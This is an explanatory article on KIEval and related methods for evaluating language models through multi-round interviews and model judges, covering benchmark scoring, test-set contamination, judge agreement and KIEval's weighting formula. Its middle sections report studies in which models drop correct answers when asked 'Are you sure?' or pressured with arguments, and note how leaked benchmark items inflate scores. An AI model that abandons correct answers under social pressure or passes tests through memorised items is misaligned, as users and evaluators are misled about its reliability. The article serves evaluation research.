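# Interview-based and multi-criteria evaluation of language models: KIEval and related frameworks

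## Background: right answers, leaked test questions and models as judges

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it answer questions and hold a conversation. Researchers mostly compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed and usually public sets of questions with listed answers. A benchmark is cheap to run and produces a single score, but the score shows little about how a model reached its answers, and it can rise simply because the questions were in the model's training data.

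Interview-based evaluation tests a model through a conversation instead of a single question, and multi-criteria evaluation gives separate scores for qualities such as logic or conciseness instead of a single score. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combined the two. A language model (the questioner) questions the model under evaluation (the candidate) over several rounds, starting from an ordinary benchmark question (the seed question). A language model acting as the judge scores each reply.

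### How benchmark accuracy works

KIEval takes some of its seed questions from ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, drew from school tests for pupils aged roughly 8 to 13. The harder part, ARC-Challenge, contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large web corpus for a sentence stating the answer. The other picked the option whose words most tend to occur near the words of the question. A typical ARC-Challenge question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", with the options luster, mass, weight and hardness. The right answer is luster, but "mineral" and "hardness" often appear near each other in ordinary text, which misled the second program.

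Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions to which the candidate gives the listed answer. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so a candidate that gets 879 right has an accuracy of 75%. Guessing at random among four options would give about 25%.

There is more than one way to find out which option a model "chose". Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for running such tests, describe two. In the letter format the prompt shows the question with its options labelled A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model predicts next. In the cloze format the prompt shows only the question. The evaluator appends each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds that text. Raw probabilities would favour short and common words, so evaluators correct for this. For ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues score an option *a* after a question *q* as

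ln [ P(*a* | *q*) / P(*a* | "Answer:") ]

which measures how much more likely the option becomes once the question is there. "Luster" is a rare word and starts at a disadvantage, and the division removes it.

Reports usually add a phrase such as "5-shot", which means that the prompt includes five solved questions before the real one. "0-shot" means there are no examples. The examples show the model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but they do not change the model itself or carry over to the next prompt. Gu and colleagues picked their five ARC examples by hand from the dataset's training set and balanced them so that the right answers do not all have the same letter.

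These details can change the score considerably. Gu and colleagues found two published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama3-8B, both with 25 examples in the prompt, of 60.2% in the cloze format and 78.6% in the letter format. The number of examples can also matter, at least for very small models. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B's letter-format score falls from 44.3% with no examples to 34.4% with five, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B gains little more than a point. It is therefore hard to compare accuracy figures without knowing the set-up behind each one. The accuracies in the KIEval paper are 5-shot.

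### What a right letter leaves open

A candidate that picks luster gets the same mark however it reached that answer. It may have used the fact that luster is the way a surface reflects light, or it may have seen the question before. It could also have ruled out mass and weight, which are too alike for either to be the single right answer, and then guessed between the other two.

Models can often pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options, and GPT-5 still got 55.7% right on ARC. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a small model trained to answer from the options alone reached 83% on a version of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

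This is not necessarily cheating, because a model that picks the right option without seeing the question is often using knowledge, though not always the knowledge the question was meant to test. Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces that models wrote while answering ARC questions they could not see. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the rest. More often, the model recalled facts about the options, or worked out what the missing question probably was and answered that. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and picked the right option, its version matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

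A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning even when it sees the full question. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gets the multiplication wrong too, and arrives at the correct 12. Advani had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters write out their steps, and had other models grade each step as right, partly flawed or wrong. On ARC, 51.4% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the threshold for sound work. However, the threshold is strict enough that one wrong step in four fails the whole trace, the graders were themselves language models, and the models tested were far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The result shows that correct answers can come with flawed reasoning, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.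 The multiple-choice format can also hide errors. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) records cases where a slightly wrong calculation still landed close enough to the right option for the model to select it.

One remedy is to ask a follow-up question. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave two models a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. Both answered correctly that the money supply increases, so they would have scored the same on accuracy. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. One model discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs, while the other gave three variations on "increasing the money supply".

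### Contamination and its routes

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) separates leaks of the question text, of the answers, and of both. The timing of a leak also matters, because developers train a model in stages.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict each next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. Test questions mostly get into this text by accident. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) list as sources the benchmark's own files, which web scrapers pick up, and blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add that people quickly copy new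 benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets. A developer who excludes the original file may therefore still collect a copy.

Fine-tuning comes after pre-training and uses far less data, typically prompts paired with good responses, to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. Test questions leak at this stage when the people assembling the prompts borrow from a benchmark or deliberately add its questions to raise the score. A model that sees the luster question in pre-training learns to predict both the question and the answer. Fine-tuning usually trains the model only on the response, so it learns to produce "luster" when given the question but isn't trained to predict the question itself.

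The effects of a leak early in pre-training also have more time to fade. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, planted five copies of the test items from a mathematics and a coding benchmark in the first 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 25-billion-token training run. Scores jumped, then fell as clean training continued, and by the end the inflation could be close to zero. Much less training follows a leak in fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, cites similar evidence as its reason for searching for leaked questions mainly in the later part of pre-training.

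Olmo 3 is also the best model for counting leaks, because its training data is public, unlike that of most leading models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data for passages close in meaning to benchmark items. They then had a language model decide which of these passages posed the same task. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for a late training stage that rewards correct answers. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

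The Olmo team had filtered its data, but standard filters look for shared strings of words or characters, and no single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the reworded pairs. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and the training data contained a different program, with different variable names, that does the same job. Whether this is a leak is debatable, since flattening a list is a stock exercise. The researchers also counted a training item as equivalent if it posed a more general task that covers the test item. They found no equivalents for MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning problems. The results show that leaks can be very common in a carefully filtered corpus, but they do not give a rate that can be applied to ARC.

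### Models as judges

A follow-up question in an interview has no listed answer, so an evaluator cannot grade the reply by matching a multiple-choice letter. Older automatic measures count the words that a reply shares with a model answer, so they penalise correct replies that are worded differently. Human graders handle such replies well but are slow and expensive. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues systematically studied using a strong language model as the grader instead.

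Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and the second turn builds on the first. In one, the candidate must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. The researchers wrote both turns in advance, so every candidate gets the same second question regardless of its first answer. KIEval's questioner instead writes its questions during the conversation.

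In the simplest form of judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 reads the conversation, comments on the reply and scores it out of 10, and a candidate's result is its average score over 160 replies. This method scales easily because each new candidate needs only its own 160 scores. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge changes.

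In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This makes fine distinctions easier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, from 15 pairs for six models to 780 for forty. Pairwise choices may also conflict with scores. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

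Either form can work with or without a reference, an answer that the judge can treat as correct and check other answers against. Without a reference, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), the mark depends on the instructions and the judge's internal model of a good answer. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of adding a reference on ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. GPT-4 had written that solution before seeing the candidates' answers. The improvement therefore came from having the judge solve the problem without being influenced by the candidates' mistakes, and this method would not help where the judge cannot solve the problem.

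MT-Bench combines qualities such as accuracy, relevance and creativity into one mark. Zheng and colleagues named this as a limitation, since an answer can be strong on one and weak on another. The alternative is to score each quality, or criterion, separately. KIEval's judge, for example, gives marks from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. An overall score can then be an average of these marks, or the judge can form an overall verdict after considering them. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes both practices.

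### Agreement, and three meanings of consistency

To check a judge, researchers have people score the same answers and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the judge's scores rise and fall in proportion to the human ones. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients measure only how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches the human ordering. All three can show a perfect correlation even when the scores differ, for example when the judge always gives exactly one point less than people do.

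Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of cases in which they agree and *e* the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict, then

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than luck. On the first turn of MT-Bench, human experts agreed with one another in 81% of the cases where neither declared a tie; with chance at 50%, the formula gives 0.62. Counting ties, they agreed in 63% of cases against a chance level of 33%, which comes to about 0.45.

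Researchers use "consistency" for three unrelated things. Yu and colleagues include consistency with earlier statements under coherence, which also covers how well a reply fits the conversation. A candidate loses coherence marks if it says in one round that luster is visible and in a later round that only a scratch test can reveal it. If it repeats the same error in every round, its accuracy mark may fall, but its coherence mark need not. In research on summaries, consistency means agreement with the source text, and the clearer name is factual consistency. A summary can be fully consistent in this sense while repeating a falsehood from its source.

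Zheng and colleagues define a judge's consistency as the share of cases in which it reaches the same result after the two answers swap places. Judge stability is the broader property of giving the same verdict when the same answer is presented again. Judge validity is whether the scores track the quality they are supposed to measure. A stable judge is not necessarily valid, since one that gave every reply a 3 would be completely stable but useless. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they kept the prompt without examples, partly because they could not tell whether the more consistent verdicts were also more accurate.

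## How KIEval questions a model

Yu and colleagues presented KIEval in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok. They call the questioner the "interactor" and the judge the "evaluator", and they wrote separate prompts for these two roles and for the candidate. In the main experiments, GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) was both questioner and judge. The seven candidates were GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2, and the small open models Mistral 7B, Yi 6B and MPT 7B.

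### From a benchmark question to an interview

KIEval starts with a random sample of questions from an existing benchmark. Yu and colleagues used 200 questions from each of these multiple-choice datasets: the easy and hard parts of ARC; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law; HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible continuation of a short scene; and C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions.

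The questioner and judge models first answer the seed questions themselves, and KIEval keeps only those they get right. A judge that cannot answer a seed question is unlikely to grade a conversation about it well. Filtering this way removes the hardest questions. It may also keep questions that GPT-4 got right without understanding them, a common weakness of multiple-choice tests. The candidate plays no part in the filtering, so every candidate can start from the same 200 questions.

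The candidate then answers the seed question, and the questioner writes an opening question based on the seed question and that answer. The paper's notation pairs the seed question with its listed answer, so the questioner can apparently check whether the candidate was right. The judge does not mark this first answer, so a candidate gains nothing directly from having memorised "luster" and can still earn full marks after picking "hardness" if it reasons well in the conversation that follows.

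From here, every round follows the same order. The candidate replies based on the conversation so far. The judge reads the conversation and its own earlier evaluations, then marks the reply. Unless the judge ends the interview, the questioner reads the conversation and writes the next question. An interview lasts at most five rounds, so one dataset takes up to 1,000 rounds. The questioner is not shown the marks, so it must find the weak points in the candidate's replies without the judge's help.

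Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Yu and colleagues switched this off and fixed the random seeds, so that a repeated run should produce the same conversation. Two candidates still get different interviews, because the follow-up questions depend on their answers, and one may get easier questions than the other. Over 200 interviews much of that luck should cancel out, but any systematic difference would remain. For example, a candidate that gives short, safe replies may leave the questioner less to probe than one that writes at length.

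### The three prompts

Yu and colleagues have the questioner act as an expert interviewer, challenging the candidate's assumptions and steering the conversation towards any misconceptions. It should stay neutral, without commenting or teaching. It must write fewer than 200 words, skip greetings, and avoid asking several questions before the candidate has replied. The rule against teaching matters because if the questioner explained in one round how minerals reflect light, a good reply in the next might show only that the candidate can repeat an explanation.

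Some of these instructions are in tension. The questioner should start by asking for the rationale behind the candidate's answer, but it must avoid having the candidate "merely explain" its choice. It should also "uncover and address" misconceptions without educating the candidate. The aim is presumably to get past a memorized justification, since a model that has seen a question with a worked solution could recite the solution as well as the answer.

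The candidate's prompt is much shorter and describes a helpful assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers concisely and accurately, again in fewer than 200 words. The questioner's prompt calls the candidate "the user". Each model is therefore prompted as if the other were its user. The candidate receives an examiner's questions as messages from someone whose instructions it should follow, which may affect how it responds when the questioner doubts its answers.

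Only the judge's prompt describes the whole arrangement, including that both parties are AI models. The judge must assess each reply on its own and in the context of the conversation, and write a brief comment before each mark. A low mark on one criterion should not influence the others.

### An invented interview

The following interview is invented. The seed question is why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon from the same drawer. One option is that the metal is at a lower temperature, and another is that metal conducts heat away from the hand faster. The candidate model was trained on the question and its answer, and it picks the second option, which is correct.

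In the first round, the questioner asks which property of the metal the answer depends on, and how wood differs. The candidate replies that metal is a good conductor and wood a poor one, so metal draws heat from the hand more quickly. The judge gives this reply high marks; it is correct, though it does little more than restate the option.

In the second round the questioner asks which spoon would feel hotter after an hour in an oven at 50 °C. The candidate replies that the wooden one would, because metal feels colder than wood. This is wrong because heat now flows from the spoon to the hand, and metal delivers it faster, so the metal spoon feels hotter. The correct answer follows from the rule about conduction that the candidate stated in the first round, but the candidate did not apply it. The judge lowers its marks for accuracy and logic, and perhaps for coherence, since the reply fits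 badly with the earlier explanation.

In the third round, the questioner asks which way heat flows between a hand and a spoon at 50 °C, without revealing that the last reply was wrong. A candidate that had made a careless mistake could correct it here, but this one repeats that metal draws heat from the hand.

A benchmark would have given the candidate full credit for its first answer. The interview reveals the gap in its understanding but not the cause, because a candidate that had never seen the question and had only learned the rule of thumb that metal feels cold would have failed at the same point.

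### When the candidate was right

Yu and colleagues also tell the questioner that the candidate's "answer is likely to be incorrect." They repeat this in stronger terms later in the prompt, next to an instruction not to validate misinformation. They probably want to keep GPT-4 from politely accepting a confident wrong answer.

The assumption is false for many candidates. GPT-3.5 answered 92.7% of the ARC-Easy test questions correctly, and even Llama 2 7B answered 73.6% correctly. The assumption fits much better for weak candidates on difficult datasets, such as MPT 7B, which scored 26.2% on C-Eval.

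The candidate never receives the instruction, so the instruction can affect the candidate's answers only through the questions. But even a neutrally worded question can suggest doubt. If the questioner asks why the candidate is sure that both spoons are at the same temperature, the candidate may treat the question as a hint that they are not.

Experiments with other set-ups show that such questions can make a model abandon a correct answer, and that models vary widely in how often they do so. In the experiment closest to KIEval, Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, gave five models 1,273 medical exam questions, each with follow-ups. One follow-up asked the model to identify and remove unsupported assumptions, without suggesting another answer. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.6%, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 92.5% to 91.8%. Asking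 for a brief review before finalising the answer hardly changed either score, so a second turn alone was not enough to lower Claude's accuracy substantially.

The effect of a follow-up's wording is hard to predict. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 dropped 72 of its 133 right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 9 of 131, and Gemini 3 Pro dropped 2 of 169. When the follow-up was "You are wrong!", GPT-5.2 dropped only 30 and Claude dropped 93.

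GPT-5.2 looks much steadier in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), which challenged 14 models on questions of fact, explanation and advice. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, at the other extreme, did so in 40%. Differences between the two studies' questions probably explain part of the contrast for GPT-5.2, which got a third of Saadat and Nemzer's problems wrong at the first attempt. A model may keep its answer when challenged on an easy fact but change it when challenged on a long calculation.

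Models can also be pressured with an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models a case for a wrong option, and the models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. KIEval's questioner is not instructed to argue for an alternative, so these rates are a poor guide to KIEval, but the differences between models are more relevant. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the rate fell from 64.3% for the smallest model to 17.5% for the largest, although size did not predict stability across families. The least stable model, Llama-3.1-8B, was in the same size range as five of KIEval's seven candidates, which had roughly 6 to 13 billion parameters.

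An early concession may also harm the candidate's later answers, because it stays in the conversation that the candidate reads before each reply. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models into accepting a false answer and then asked the original question again. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when it saw the full conversation, and in 42 when a neutral history replaced it. The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same comparison showed no clear effect. Repeatedly challenging a model's answers can also lower its accuracy. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 31.6% to as low as 26.8% when "Are you sure?" followed every answer for nine turns, and from 31.5% to 19.1% with "You are wrong".

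A KIEval score therefore probably reflects both what a model knows and how firmly it keeps its answers when questioned. This mainly disadvantages candidates that started out right, since a candidate with a wrong answer may benefit from an invitation to reconsider. A model that drops a correct answer at the first neutral question sometimes does so because it knew the answer only weakly. But GPT-5.2 gave way far more often to "Are you sure?" than to a flat contradiction, so in that case the phrasing seems to matter more than the knowledge.

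None of these experiments used KIEval's prompt, so the size of the effect in KIEval is unknown. Yu and colleagues tested KIEval without early stopping and without their weighting of rounds, but they did not change the questioner's prompt. One could measure the effect fairly easily by running the interviews with and without the assumption and comparing the candidates that began with a right answer.

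### Ending an interview early

The judge can end an interview after any reply by setting a flag in its output and picking a reason from a list: off topic, empty response, rule violation, repetition or unpermitted role shift. A role shift occurs when the candidate stops acting as the assistant, for instance by asking the interview questions itself. A wrong answer is not on the list, so the mistake about the oven would not end the spoon interview, but repeating it round after round might.

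In the body of the paper, Yu and colleagues give reasons for stopping the interview that differ slightly from those in the prompt. They add hallucinated content, meaning invented material presented as fact, and omit repetition and rule violations. The judge works from the prompt, so it has no matching reason to choose if a candidate invents an experiment to support its claim. It can mark the reply down for accuracy and continue, or stop the interview under another label.

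Yu and colleagues also report the average number of valid rounds, as a sign of how well a candidate keeps up a meaningful conversation. On ARC-Easy, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.97 rounds out of five and MPT 7B 4.34. All seven candidates had their shortest interviews on C-Eval, where MPT 7B averaged 3.52. Yi 6B averaged only 3.66 there, even though it had the highest benchmark accuracy of the seven.

Early stopping seems to make KIEval's scores agree slightly more with human scores. Without it, the Pearson correlation between the two fell from 0.768 to 0.737. The test used only 100 sets of conversations, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

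### Why the judge is a separate role

Yu and colleagues separated questioning from marking so that a finished conversation can go to a different judge, or to the same judge several times with a vote among the verdicts. Having one model do both jobs would be simpler, but replacing it would change both the questions and the marking, and nobody could tell which had changed the score. They also tried Claude 3 Opus as the judge for three candidates. It gave higher marks than GPT-4 but ranked the three in the same order.

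The separation is not complete. The judge decides when an interview stops, so the first judge determines how much conversation a second judge can read. With GPT-4 as both interviewer and judge, a misconception in GPT-4 could also affect both a question and the mark for the reply. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) lists this kind of limitation for interactive evaluation in general, since its reliability depends largely on the interviewing model.

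It also depends on that model staying available. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, one in March and one in October 2026, and both have passed. The code that Yu and colleagues released lets a user choose another model, but a new questioner will ask different questions, so fixed random seeds cannot reproduce the original interviews. A new judge can still score saved conversations.

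### Cost

Interviewing one candidate for 1,000 rounds cost about $27 in GPT-4 fees at 2024 prices. On average, the questioner read 557,000 tokens and wrote 28,000, while the judge read 1,546,000 and wrote 203,000. These counts fit the total if GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, in which case the judge would account for about three quarters of the bill. The judge rereads the growing conversation and its own evaluations in every round, and writes a comment for every mark. All five datasets would cost roughly $140 per candidate. Running the candidate is extra, and took from 0.74 GPU hours per dataset for Llama 2 7B to 9.38 for Llama 2 70B.

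Each further candidate adds the same amount, so the cost grows linearly. Yu and colleagues set this against pairwise comparison, at $16 for each pair of models:

| Models | KIEval | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27 | $16 |
| 10 | $279 | $720 |
| 100 | $2,796 | $79,200 |

Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. On these figures, KIEval costs less than pairwise comparison when there are five or more models. The saving comes from marking each reply on its own, not from the interview. The pairwise figures assume that every model is compared with every other. Comparing each model with one fixed opponent would also avoid the quadratic growth.

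## How KIEval turns a conversation into scores

After every reply, KIEval's judge gives six marks, one for each of five criteria and one for overall performance. A formula then combines the marks from all rounds into a KIEval score for each criterion and an overall KIEval score.

### The five criteria

The criteria are easiest to tell apart in replies that fall short on only one of them. The replies below are invented answers to the oven question from the spoon interview: would a metal or a wooden spoon feel hotter after an hour at 50 °C? The metal spoon would, because metal passes heat to the hand faster.

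| Criterion | What the judge looks for | A reply that fails only here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | True statements | "The metal one. Heat leaves metal faster because metal has no electrons to slow it down." |
| Logic | Sound reasoning and well-supported conclusions | "The metal one. It is shinier than wood, so it must feel hotter." |
| Relevance | Staying on topic and in the role of an assistant | "Wood conducts heat poorly, which is why many pans have wooden handles." |
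| Coherence | Fit with the conversation and with earlier statements | "The metal one, because it passes heat to the hand faster." (The candidate chose the wooden one a round earlier and does not mention the change.) |
| Conciseness | Brevity and clarity, without padding or repetition | "What an interesting question! Metal conducts heat. Because metal conducts heat, heat moves through it. So the metal one feels hotter, since it conducts heat." |

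The physics in the accuracy example is wrong, since electrons make metals good conductors, but the conclusion would follow if the claim were true. In the logic example, metal is shinier and does feel hotter, but its shine doesn't make it feel hotter.

In the coherence example, the candidate corrects a mistake, but a judge that applies the definition strictly would still lower the coherence score because the reply contradicts an earlier statement. The score would probably drop less if the candidate openly said its earlier statement was wrong. This matters in KIEval because good questioning should lead candidates to revise their answers.

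Real replies often fail on several criteria at once. A reply about football, for example, would be irrelevant and break the flow of the conversation.

### The four-point scale

All marks are whole numbers from 1 to 4. A 1 means poor, with significant deficiencies, and a 2 means below average, with noticeable weaknesses. A 3 means above average, with only minor shortcomings, and a 4 means strong. Yu and colleagues chose this scale, which has no middle mark, to encourage decisive verdicts.

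The same four descriptions apply to every criterion. They do not specify how many factual errors separate a 3 from a 2 on accuracy, or how much padding lowers a conciseness score by a point. The judge has to set these thresholds itself, and a different judge may set different ones.

### The overall mark

The judge, GPT-4, sets the overall score directly instead of averaging the other five. It seems to have based this score mostly on accuracy and logic. On the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, for example, MPT 7B scored 39.5 for accuracy, 40.2 for logic, 72.7 for relevance, 51.5 for coherence and 64.0 for conciseness. These average 53.6, but its overall score was 44.9.

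This makes sense in a test of knowledge, since a plain average would reward short, on-topic replies that are wrong. The choice can also affect how two models compare. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 70B beat Llama 2 13B by 80.1 to 78.5 overall. A plain average of the five criteria would have tied them at about 81, because the larger model was more accurate but wordier.

### The weighted average

If *s*ᵢ is the mark in round *i* and *n* is the number of rounds, the score is

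Σ *s*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ = exp(−*i*/*n*)

The weights *w*ᵢ shrink from round to round, so early replies count for more. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 1 and 4. The following example has two invented candidates, one that starts well and collapses and one that starts badly and recovers:

| Round | Weight | Share of total weight | Collapsing candidate | Recovering candidate |
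|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.819 | 29% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 23% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.549 | 19% | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 16% | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 13% | 1 | 4 |
| Plain average | | | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Weighted average | | | 3.11 | 2.48 |

For the collapsing candidate, the weighted marks add up to 8.87 and the weights to 2.86, which gives a score of 3.11. Both candidates earned the same five marks, but the difference in order changes the score by 0.63 on a scale three marks wide. The first round counts 2.2 times as much as the fifth.

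Early replies probably matter even more for the overall score than these weights suggest. The prompt asks the judge to base the overall mark on the whole interview, not just the latest reply, so the first reply can influence all five overall marks. If the judge averaged the quality of all the replies so far, the first reply would determine 53% of the overall score and the fifth less than 3%. GPT-4 probably didn't calculate an exact average, but any judge that follows the instruction will shift some weight towards the start.

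### Whether early rounds deserve more weight

Yu and colleagues say little about why they give early rounds more weight, except that the score should emphasise "sustained and high-quality conversations". But emphasising sustained conversations seems like a reason to give later rounds at least as much weight.

Giving early rounds extra weight also conflicts with the aim of testing depth. The first question is usually closest to the seed question, so a candidate that has memorised a worked solution is most likely to do well there. If the candidate in the spoon interview, which began well and then failed on the hot spoon, got accuracy marks of 4, 2 and 1, its plain average would be 2.33 and its weighted average 2.67. The weighting would hide part of the failure that the follow-up questions exposed.

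Favouring early rounds also makes sense because interviews diverge as they go on, so the early rounds allow the fairest comparison. An early mistake can also spoil later replies, so equal weights could penalise a candidate several times for one error.

Falling weights are defensible for ranking models that have not seen the questions, but equal or rising weights seem more suitable for testing whether a model understands the answers it gets right. Publishing the average mark for each round would also help, since a single score cannot show whether a candidate's answers deteriorated or recovered during the conversation.

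### What the published formula leaves open

Yu and colleagues write that a score of 1.0 indicates perfect performance. But a candidate with a 4 in every round has a weighted average of 4, and the published results are on a scale up to 100. They must have converted the marks, but neither their paper nor the usage instructions for their code explain how.

Two obvious methods would convert an average mark between 1 and 4 to a score out of 100. Dividing the average by 4 would give a candidate with the lowest mark in every round a score of 25. Subtracting 1 and then dividing by 3 would give the same candidate 0. MPT 7B's 44.9 on C-Eval would correspond to an average mark of 1.80 with the first method and 2.35 with the second. The choice affects how poor a performance a low score represents, but not the ranking of the candidates or the correlation with human scores, because both methods only shift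 and stretch the scale.

The treatment of interviews that end early is also unclear, and this could change the ranking. Suppose a candidate gets a 4 and then a 1, and the judge stops the interview after the second reply. The result depends on what happens to the three missing rounds:

| Treatment of the missing rounds | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Leave them out and set *n* to 2 | 2.87 |
| Leave them out and keep *n* at 5 | 2.65 |
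| Count each as a 1 | 1.86 |
| Count each as a 0 | 1.38 |

Leaving out the missing rounds would protect a failing candidate from further low marks. Counting them as 0 would heavily penalize stopping early and hurt weak candidates most, because their interviews are the shortest.

One published result makes it less likely that missing rounds count as 0. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B's interviews averaged 4.44 rounds with GPT-4 as judge. If the missing rounds counted as 0, the model could score at most about 93 out of 100, even with full marks in every other round. Yet it scored 98.0 for relevance with Claude 3 Opus as judge. Either the missing rounds did not count as 0, or the interviews ran longer with Claude as judge than with GPT-4.

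Anyone who wants to compare a new run with the published scores therefore needs to check both rules in the scoring code itself.

### Whether weighting and early stopping help

Yu and colleagues tested the two features by removing them, separately and together, and checking how closely the resulting scores matched human scores. They used the 100 sets of conversations from their study of human agreement.

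| Falling weights | Early stopping | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.768 | 0.759 | 0.625 |
| No | Yes | 0.730 | 0.721 | 0.588 |
| Yes | No | 0.737 | 0.751 | 0.623 |
| No | No | 0.691 | 0.715 | 0.588 |

The weighting improves all three measures by similar amounts. Early stopping raises the Pearson correlation but hardly changes the two rank correlations, so it seems to affect the size of the score gaps between conversations more than the order in which the conversations rank.

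The 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation of 0.768 is about 0.67 to 0.84, which includes the other three values. The four versions scored the same conversations, so the differences between them are probably more reliable than this interval suggests, but Yu and colleagues do not report a test of those differences.

Yu and colleagues also do not explain how they got human scores for whole conversations in this test. In the main study of human agreement, the raters judged only one round of each conversation, and weighting rounds has no effect on a single round. If the test reused those single-round scores, and the rounds came mostly from early in the interviews, giving early rounds more weight would have raised the correlation automatically.

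Even a clear improvement would show only that the weighted score is closer to people's impression of a conversation, not that it is better at detecting shallow knowledge. Yu and colleagues compared falling weights only with equal ones, so we don't know how rising weights would have performed.

### Results from 2024

The table gives the main results for the seven candidates. Accuracy and KIEval scores are averages over the five datasets. AlpacaEval is the percentage of cases in which a judge model preferred the candidate's answer to a reference model's, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

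| Candidate | Accuracy | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | KIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.1 | 81.7 | 8.39 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70.2 | 92.7 | 6.86 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 81.1 | 6.65 | 77.0 |
| Yi 6B | 75.4 | 54.5 | 4.86 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 65.5 | 6.84 | 73.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4 | 71.4 | 6.27 | 72.4 |
| MPT 7B | 36.8 | 43.4 | 5.42 | 62.2 |

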